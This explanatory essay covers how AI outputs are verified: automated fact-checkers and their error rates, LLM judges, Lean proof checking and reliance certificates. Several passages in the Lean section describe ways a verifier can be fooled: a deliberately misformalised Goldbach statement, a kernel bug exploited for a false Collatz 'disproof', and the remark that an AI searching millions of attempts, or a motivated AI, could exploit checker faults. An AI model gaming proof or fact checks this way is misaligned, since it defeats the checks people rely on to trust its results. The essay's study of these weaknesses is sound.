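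The automated FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human average if the researchers picked the best version for each system. But the version that best matched the average wasn't the best at judging individual claims. For ChatGPT's biographies, a checker built on a small LLaMA model estimated an average of 58.7 percent, almost exactly the human figure, while a checker built on ChatGPT estimated 65.1 percent. The ChatGPT checker was better at picking out unsupported claims, with an F1 score of 80 compared with 71. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags.) The LLaMA checker made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and cancelled out. It is therefore the better choice for measuring ChatGPT's average, but the ChatGPT checker is more useful to someone reading a single biography.

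*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* also compared the two programs with people who could search the whole internet. Three people judged each of 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70 percent of the claims, SAFE on 84 percent, and the paper's own program, BAFE, on 89 percent. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and searches Google once for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. It took 7 minutes and cost 7 cents per answer, compared with 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE.

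These agreement rates don't separate false claims that a program passed from true claims that it rejected. If 90 percent of claims are true, a program that passes every claim will agree with accurate raters 90 percent of the time.

### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Later systems mostly tried to make checking more efficient. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to split an answer into claims and judge them in a single step, because older programs could take more than 100 seconds per answer. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to group related claims, search only when uncertain and reuse the results.

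They also measured how often each system accepted claims that the test data labelled unsupported. The table also includes VeriScore, which checks only verifiable statements, and FIRE, which keeps searching until it can classify the claim.

| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed, VeriFastScore data (%) | Unsupported claims passed, FaStFact-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 57 | 47 |
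| SAFE | 107 | 64 | 66 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55 | 50 |
| FIRE | 38 | 64 | 48 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38 | 36 |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 42 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69 | 42 |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE searched the most but accepted about two thirds of them. Training helped much more than extra searching. Before it was trained for EAVer, Qwen3-8B accepted about 90 percent of the unsupported claims on both sets.

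The rates may be somewhat too pessimistic. People labelled the claims in FaStFact-Bench, but VeriFastScore's data are synthetic, so some of its labels may be wrong. The table also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026 with access to search, which would probably miss fewer errors.

### Splitting and lost context

A language model can split a simple text into claims fairly easily. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

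A model may also fail to split a sentence that contains more than one claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers tended to pass such sentences after finding evidence for only one part. If a program kept the sentence about Curie's two prizes whole, a checker could find evidence for the 1903 prize and pass the entire sentence, including the wrong date of 1910.

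According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improves a check when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Otherwise it can make no difference or make the check worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed that would guarantee that splitting preserves truth.

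Lost context can make a good claim impossible to check. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* gives the example of a claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film", without naming the film. Adding the title isn't always enough. FActScore rejected the claim that Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it used only the page about Lanny Flaherty, the actor whose biography it was checking.

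### Missing and misleading sources

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT checker. In 70 percent of the cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17 percent, the right passage was retrieved, but an irrelevant one led the model to the wrong verdict. Only 3 percent were plain misreadings of the right passage, so missing evidence caused many more of these errors than misread evidence.

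A claim marked "not supported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence of 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. Wikipedia also contradicts itself in places, for example about how many awards a film producer won.

A passage can look relevant but mislead a checker. Zheng and colleagues describe a check of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. Many pages mention that year because he received the 1921 prize in 1922. EAVer's verdicts were right on 85 percent of claims where its confidence was high, 80 percent where it was low, and 67 percent where it was in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the middle group contains familiar-sounding claims that lead to vague searches, while obscure names lead to precise ones. The false date in the Curie biography could mislead a checker in a similar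 way, because she isolated metallic radium in 1910.

*FactReasoner* (2025) maps the logical relations between claims and retrieved passages and uses them to calculate how likely each claim is to be true. This can help when passages disagree, but not when the search missed the relevant page.

### True claims in a misleading answer

An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

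FActScore couldn't distinguish the original summaries from the altered ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. GPT-4o-mini did better when given the whole text at once, but reached only 0.64. Stronger models would probably do better, but a checker that examines each event separately will miss the problem however good its model is. The paper's remedy is to also check the order of events, which improved on the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 percent. A text that passes this check can still mislead in other ways. *SoK* points out that readers often infer more from a sentence than it states.

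Omissions are even harder to detect, because there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues give an example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The Curie biography would score 100 percent if its date were corrected, even though it doesn't mention radioactivity.

Wei and colleagues partly addressed this with a score called F1@K. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, it counts recall as well as accuracy, with recall based on the length of answer that people prefer. A very short answer therefore can't get a high score just by avoiding mistakes. But the score counts true claims regardless of their importance. An answer about a drug could score well by listing many true facts about its history, even if it omitted a dangerous interaction.

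### Language models as judges

In most of these systems, a language model gives the final verdict. Developers also use models to judge whole answers, often by choosing the better of two. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges from nine companies, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks.

On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of answers much as Arena's visitors do, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 percent of the time. Because two judges sometimes agree by luck, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

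kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench it ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51.

Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, can't fully explain it. If the three possible verdicts (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called ties. If the kappas include those ties, that could account for much of the gap.

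JudgeBench is more relevant to fact-checking because its labels record which answer is correct, not which one people prefer. Agreement with these labels ranged from 65 to 96 percent, and kappa from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may therefore be poor at judging correctness.

Consistency doesn't show that a verdict is correct either. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same questions, Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict, with a reliability of 0.992. But it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, even though each answer appeared in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar bias, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. None of the 21 judges showed more than a tiny preference for longer answers.

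The tests used pairs of answers, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where models had it, so the results don't give an error rate for verdicts on single claims. For example, a judge checking only one claim can't favour an answer because of its position in a pair.

A judge's accuracy may also depend on the language. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) had a small Qwen model choose between good answers and deliberately damaged versions of them. The model was right about 82 percent of the time in English and 66 percent in Swahili. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language.

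### How much a passed check is worth

The calculation for a checked answer also works for a single claim. Suppose 90 percent of a model's claims are true, and a checker passes 95 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed claim is true is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.966

and the chance that a flagged claim is false is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.609

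Out of 1,000 claims, the checker passes 855 true ones and 30 false ones. It flags 70 false claims and 45 true ones. A user who needs a 95 percent chance that a claim is true can now accept the passed claims, but shouldn't delete the flagged ones without reviewing them, because 39 percent of them are true.

The table shows how the results change under other assumptions. The checker passes 95 percent of true claims in every row. The rates of 36 and 66 percent are the best and worst results of the search-based systems on FaStFact-Bench.

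| True before the check (%) | False claims passed (%) | Passed claims that are true (%) | Flagged claims that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 96.6 | 60.9 |
| 90 | 36 | 96.0 | 58.7 |
| 90 | 66 | 92.8 | 43.0 |
| 60 | 30 | 82.6 | 90.3 |
| 99 | 30 | 99.7 | 12.4 |

On an obscure topic where only 60 percent of claims are true, a claim that passes the check is still less likely to be true than an unchecked claim in the first row. When 99 percent of claims are true, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, and readers may learn to ignore them.

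A long answer can still contain an error after all its claims have passed the check. If each of 30 claims has a 96.6 percent chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is about 36 percent, compared with 4 percent without the check. Independence is a reasonable approximation within one answer because *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found only a weak correlation, of about 0.1, between neighbouring errors. But error rates are much higher on some topics than on others, so the chance for a particular answer could be much higher or lower than 36 percent.

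### Showing the verdicts to readers

Researchers often use these tools to calculate another average score for each model. Min and colleagues ran FActScore on 6,500 biographies and reported a single score for each of 12 models and for human writers. The program judged every claim to calculate those scores, so it could have shown each verdict to someone reading the biography. The reader could then correct a wrong date, or ignore an error that didn't matter to them. A company could also remove doubtful claims automatically, as conformal methods do, but the reader wouldn't see what was missing.

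How well this works depends on what accompanies the verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers about three science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a second AI. The published averages imply the acceptance rates below.

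| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Time per correct judgment (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91 | 26 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84 | 19 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98 | 60 | 25 |

The AI explanations saved time, but people who relied on them accepted most of the wrong answers. The test put the explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers instructed the second AI to justify each answer but told participants it would check whether the answer was correct. A checker that looked for errors would probably have misled people less often.

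Evidence seems to help if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents one click away. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10 to 28 percent of people had clicked them. Here, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. But they were paid to assess claims, so ordinary readers may be less thorough.

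*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. A checker should therefore show the passage behind its verdict, not just an argument for it. A citation mark alone can be a poor guide to whether a sentence is supported. In Perplexity's biographies from 2023, 36.0 percent of supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6 percent of unsupported ones.

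### Who checks the checker?

The pass rates in the Bayes calculation are averages over test claims. If a claim about a little-known architect passes, the reader needs the rates for similar claims, which raises the reference class problem again. FIRE's rates varied in the EAVer tests, where it passed 64 percent of unsupported claims on one set and 48 percent on the other. A second checker could test the first, but its error rates would also be averages.

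Human raters can't settle every claim either. When two freelancers judged the same claims for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent, depending on which system had generated the claims. Many of the disagreements had no clear solution. One was about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, since he is widely credited with inventing the metal detector but only commercialised it.

A reader can inspect a verdict that points to evidence, even without knowing how often the checker is wrong. If an answer dates Curie's prize to 1910, and the checker flags the date and shows the Nobel record for 1911, the reader can see the mistake. The checker only had to find the right record. A bare confidence score of 0.8 gives the reader no evidence to inspect.

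Inspection has its own weaknesses. The reader has to trust the source, usually because of its past record. They also have to read the passage, since a correct verdict may come with evidence that doesn't support it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found this problem to be common on current benchmarks. Sometimes there is no passage to show. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the connection. To confirm the error, a reader would have to read both pages in full, and even then couldn't rule out that she was an uncredited extra.

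A claim is easiest to inspect when it comes down to arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares claims about company finances with filed accounts and uses a logic program to check the calculation. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. A reader who doubts one of its verdicts can look up the same figures and redo the calculation.

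## A machine-checked proof: an output that can be verified by itself

Redoing a calculation can settle a claim about a company's accounts, and a program called a proof checker does something similar for mathematics. It goes through an argument step by step and rejects it if any step fails. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since 2008, and that a proof checker had accepted the proof.

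PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public model from Anthropic, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, read the proof and wrote a shorter exposition for experts.

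Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He still believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. An earlier attempted proof, which he blogged about in 2019, had turned out to be wrong.

### What the theorem states

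To answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s, an ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions at once. If the string contains a repeating pattern, a quantum computer may need exponentially fewer looks. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers uses such a pattern.

The theorem rules out an exponential saving in the number of looks at the string needed to answer yes-or-no questions about random strings, which almost never have a pattern. For all but a small fraction of strings, an ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes, using a number of looks that grows at most like a fixed power of the quantum computer's number. If that power were three, 100 quantum looks would correspond to about a million ordinary ones, whereas exponential growth could mean 2^100, a number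 with 31 digits. As Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the theorem limits only the number of looks, not the total computing time.

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had reduced the question to one about polynomials. After T looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, in which no term multiplies more than 2T of them. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI gives an example with four bits:

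f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes f by 0.2 when bit 2 is 1 and not at all when bit 2 is 0, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Bit 2 also has an influence of 0.02, and bit 3 has 0.01.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of this kind varies appreciably, some bit has a substantial influence on it, however many bits there are. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read an influential bit, simplify the polynomial, and repeat until no influential bit remains. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer can estimate the probability of a yes.

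### Two lines of Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Authors can draw on a shared library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A very short proof looks like this:

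```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  decide
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The second is the proof, which is an instruction to prove the theorem by calculation. *Introduction to Lean* explains that the kernel does this calculation itself while checking the proof. If Lean accepts the proof, then 2 + 2 = 4 follows from Lean's definitions of the numbers, addition and equality. Changing the 4 to a 5 would make Lean reject the proof.

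A rejection is less informative, because the theorem may be false, or the author may have left out a step or mistyped a name.

### Why the model's accuracy hardly matters

When a fallible checker passes a claim, the chance that the claim is true still depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. If a checker passes 95 percent of correct proofs and 36 percent of wrong ones, as the best of the fact-checkers does, a proof that passes has a 2.6 percent chance of being correct.

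Now suppose that a checker passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) = 0.9999

A benchmark score for the model would add almost nothing to the kernel's check. The reference class problem also matters much less, because the kernel checks this particular proof and nobody has to decide which other proofs it resembles.

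The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and it could be far too low if an AI system searches the checker for weaknesses. A system that makes millions of attempts and submits whatever passes will tend to find any that exist.

### Did Lean check the right statement?

The kernel can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

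That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement without a fault in the checker. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Instead of requiring the sum of the primes to equal the even number, Karazoupis required the sum minus the even number to be zero. The primes 3 and 3 then met the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six versions of the kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

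The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a documented mismatch between a paper and its Lean code. Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Among the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 such cases, where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The paper may well prove the conjecture, but anyone who assumed that the Lean code covered it would be mistaken.

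The formal statement can also be an easier version of the intended problem without anyone noticing. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked within the hour for someone to confirm that the statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Aristotle had solved a weaker version than the one Erdős intended.

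Such mismatches are harder to rule out for some theorems than for others. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture needs little more than polynomials and averages, so a mathematician who knows Lean has much less to read. PSI's code also includes the original conjecture as a separate formal statement, and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026).

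### The written proof may still be wrong

An AI system that finds a proof often produces two versions, one in ordinary mathematical prose and one in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that acceptance of the second doesn't make the first correct. They took the true statement that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. A user who heard only that "the proof" had passed would still have a wrong proof on paper.

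They also compared the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code requires five. The result Lean checked is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. They don't claim that the paper's estimate is wrong.

Lean therefore verifies only the formal theorem, not the rest of the output. The experts who read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof checked that the written argument is sound and could explain why the theorem is true. Few people could explain that from a Lean file of several million lines.

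### Axioms and faults in the checker

Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add new axioms, and one that contradicts the others makes every statement provable. A one-line command lists the axioms behind a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises checking that the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. The command also shows whether the proof relies on "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning.

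The same manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit a bug or mislead the reader. In its strictest check, a person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel, and checks that it proves exactly the trusted statement. This prevents a submission from changing the theorem unnoticed, but it can't correct a mistake in the trusted file.

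The kernel can also have faults. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of a different bug. After another researcher reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

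*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the four additional kernels that came with Lean by October. Under close human supervision, Claude models wrote one of these kernels and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Because a bug in the software that runs this kernel could still let an error through, the developers also made a version in another programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses.

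The record so far is good. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. His count evidently leaves out the Collatz "disproof". He also thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining faults, so he was not completely sure of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced that day, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. But he saw no sign of such an exploit and bet that the proof would stand.

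A proof's size also limits who can repeat the check. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Program tests and citation checks

Programmers more often run tests, which compare a program's output with the right answer for chosen inputs. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It gives the right answer for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 but gets 2100 wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a test of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the fault 47 percent of the time.

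Lean can verify software too. A proof that the program follows the calendar's rule would cover every year, including those no tester thought of. But someone would still have to write the rule correctly. A person who believed that every fourth year is a leap year could put that mistake in both the program and the rule, and the proof could then succeed even though the program was wrong. A test can expose the mistake if the expected answer for 2100 comes from a separate source, such as a printed calendar.

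Checking that a citation exists is weaker still. It catches invented papers but can't establish that a real paper supports the sentence citing it. Aaronson recounts that after PSI's announcement, a computer scientist wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". A chatbot could write the same sentence and cite PSI's paper. The paper exists and its theorem is true, but the sentence is false because the theorem doesn't affect Shor's factoring method or many other quantum speedups. To find the error, a careful reader or a fallible fact-checker has to compare the sentence with the source.

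### Which answers allow a proof

An answer can be verified by itself if someone can state exactly what would make it right and the answer contains everything needed to test that. If a model claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can check this with a calculator. A school can confirm that a timetable has no clashes by comparing its entries, however the model produced it. The claim that no timetable could use fewer rooms is harder to verify, because it covers every possible timetable and so needs a proof.

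Most everyday claims depend on facts outside the answer. Lean cannot check when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize. Someone could add the year as an axiom, but Lean would accept 1910 as readily as the correct year, 1911. Medical arguments have the same problem. Given the axioms that a drug is safe for all adults and that a patient is an adult, Lean will confirm the inference that the drug is safe for the patient, but it cannot check whether the drug is safe for all adults.

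Other claims are too vague to state formally. Before anyone could prove that an employer gave "reasonable notice", they would have to define the phrase, and the dispute is usually about the definition.

Many answers contain a part that a program can check. For example, a calculator can confirm that a 25-year loan of $200,000 at 5 percent interest costs about $1,169 a month, but not that the bank will offer that rate or that the borrower will still be able to pay in ten years.

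## The reliance certificate: support for one recommendation when no answer key exists

Suppose a college asks a language model whether to buy laptops or tablets for its students, and the model recommends laptops. The college can't look up the right answer or confirm it with a proof checker. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) ask when someone in this position is justified in acting on the model's advice. They propose asking the model many versions of the question to see how widely the recommendation holds. They call the record of the results a reliance certificate.

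### Four degrees of warrant

In philosophy, warrant is the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. Vardi and Sedoc apply the idea to recommendations, using "epistemic warrant" to mean the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. They start with the situation in the question, such as buying for college students. A refinement is a more specific case, such as engineering students. An extension is a broader case, such as students of all ages, or a related one, such as high-school students.

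| Category | Support in the situation described | Support in every reasonable refinement | Support in every reasonable extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warrant | no | – | – |
| Conditional warrant | yes | no | – |
| Basic warrant | yes | yes | no |
| Strong warrant | yes | yes | yes |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so the certificate uses the model's behaviour as evidence. The model first gives a recommendation at a temperature of 0, and four tiers of tests follow:

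- Tier 0 repeats the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
- Tier 1 makes changes that shouldn't matter. It swaps the order of the options, asks which is worse instead of which is better, does both at once, or replaces a word with a close synonym. There are about four such versions per question.
- Tier 2 asks about eight refinements.
- Tier 3 asks about eight extensions.

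Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the new versions. The recommendation fails a tier if the tested model's preference changes even once. A recommendation that first fails at tier 0 or 1 gets no warrant, one that first fails at tier 2 gets conditional warrant, and one that first fails at tier 3 gets basic warrant. A recommendation that passes every tier gets strong warrant.

### Laptops or tablets?

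The example below uses a question from Vardi and Sedoc's paper with invented results.

| Tier | Example of a question | Times asked | Times the model preferred tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Which is better for college students, a laptop or a tablet? | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | Which is worse for college students, a tablet or a laptop? | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Which is better for art students, a laptop or a tablet? | 8 | 1 |
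| 3 | Which is better for primary school pupils, a laptop or a tablet? | 8 | 3 |

The recommendation passes tiers 0 and 1 but fails tier 2, so it has conditional warrant. The college now knows to check how many of its students study art. An engineering college can ignore the exception, while an art college should reconsider. The reversals in tier 3 are a reason not to buy laptops for a primary school, but they don't count against buying them for college students.

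If the model had also preferred laptops for art students, the recommendation would have had basic warrant. If there had been no reversals in tier 3 either, it would have had strong warrant. If the answer had changed with the order of the options, the recommendation would have had no warrant. Such a change isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model's answer may reasonably vary when two options are about equally good, in which case the college loses little by choosing either.

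One reversal fails a tier, so a stray answer can lower the category. If a model gave stray answers to 2 percent of questions at random, a recommendation that deserved strong warrant would pass all 30 tests only about 55 percent of the time. Passing all eight refinements is also limited evidence, because eight is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all reasonable refinements, passing them all would give 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 31 percent of reasonable refinements would change the answer. The certificate records the counts for each tier, so users can at least distinguish one reversal from eight.

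### Testing the certificate

Vardi and Sedoc couldn't compare the certificates with the true degrees of warrant, so they checked whether the results followed the patterns they would expect if the certificates measured warrant.

To check the altered questions, they first had eighteen people compare 24 of them with the originals and judge whether each was equally broad, narrower, broader or merely related. The majority's judgment matched the intended tier for 23 of the 24.

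For the next test, the researchers used 40 questions on subjects such as hiring and hospitality, in ten sets of four, with one question in each set for each degree of warrant. Experts wrote half of the sets and reviewed the other half before any model answered them. The researchers coded the categories from 0 for no warrant to 3 for strong warrant and tested whether the models' results rose in the expected order. The trend was statistically significant for five of the six models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the averages for the four groups were 0.3, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. The exception was GPT-4.1-nano, whose recommendations got no warrant on 36 of the 40 questions.

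The categories matched the experts' exactly on 60 percent of the questions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 percent for GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The experts had also named the better option on 30 of the questions. On those, every model recommendation with at least conditional warrant matched the experts' choice. This is the best evidence that the certificate helps identify good advice, though it comes from only 30 questions.

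The largest test used 100 questions on 22 topics from real conversations with chatbots. About 21 people answered each question, and Vardi and Sedoc measured how much they agreed with one another:

consensus = |number choosing the first option − number choosing the second| / total number

If 16 of 20 people choose laptops, the consensus is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6. Recommendations with more warrant tended to come on questions where people agreed more. The correlation was statistically significant for six of the seven models, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.15 and not significant. The results changed little after controlling for how long people took to answer, a rough sign of difficulty.

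Tier 1 contributed most to this relationship. Adding it to tier 0 significantly improved the prediction of consensus for six models. Adding tier 2 helped significantly for four models, and adding tier 3 didn't help significantly for any. Tier 3 only separates basic from strong warrant, and no model had more than 14 recommendations with basic warrant, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Still, there is little evidence so far that distinguishing basic from strong warrant is useful.

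### Is it better than asking for confidence?

Asking the model how confident it is would take much less work. Vardi and Sedoc did this after each recommendation, and the correlation between stated confidence and warrant ranged from 0.22 to 0.64. The two sometimes differed sharply. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both reported 100 percent confidence, but their recommendations failed tiers 0 and 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45 percent confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every tier.

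The table shows how much of the variation in human consensus each measure explains, with all the measures converted to ranks. The first column is calculated from the published correlations.

| Model | Certificate alone (%) | Stated confidence alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 24 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 31 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 14 | 8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27 | 15 | 30 |
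| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 | 16 | 35 |

Adding the certificate to stated confidence improved the prediction significantly for five models, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Llama 3.1 8B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable Claude and GPT models in the study, a single question about confidence predicted consensus slightly better than about 30 test questions did, though these differences could be due to chance. The certificate's main advantage is that, unlike a confidence score, it can show the college that art students are an exception.

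### Reliabilism: judging the process

Philosophers have long asked whether a good track record justifies accepting a single answer. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Such processes include good reasoning and clear perception, but not guesswork or wishful thinking. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses it from a great distance, because beliefs formed up close are more often true. A person can be justified in holding a belief without being able to give reasons for it, for example after forgetting the evidence.

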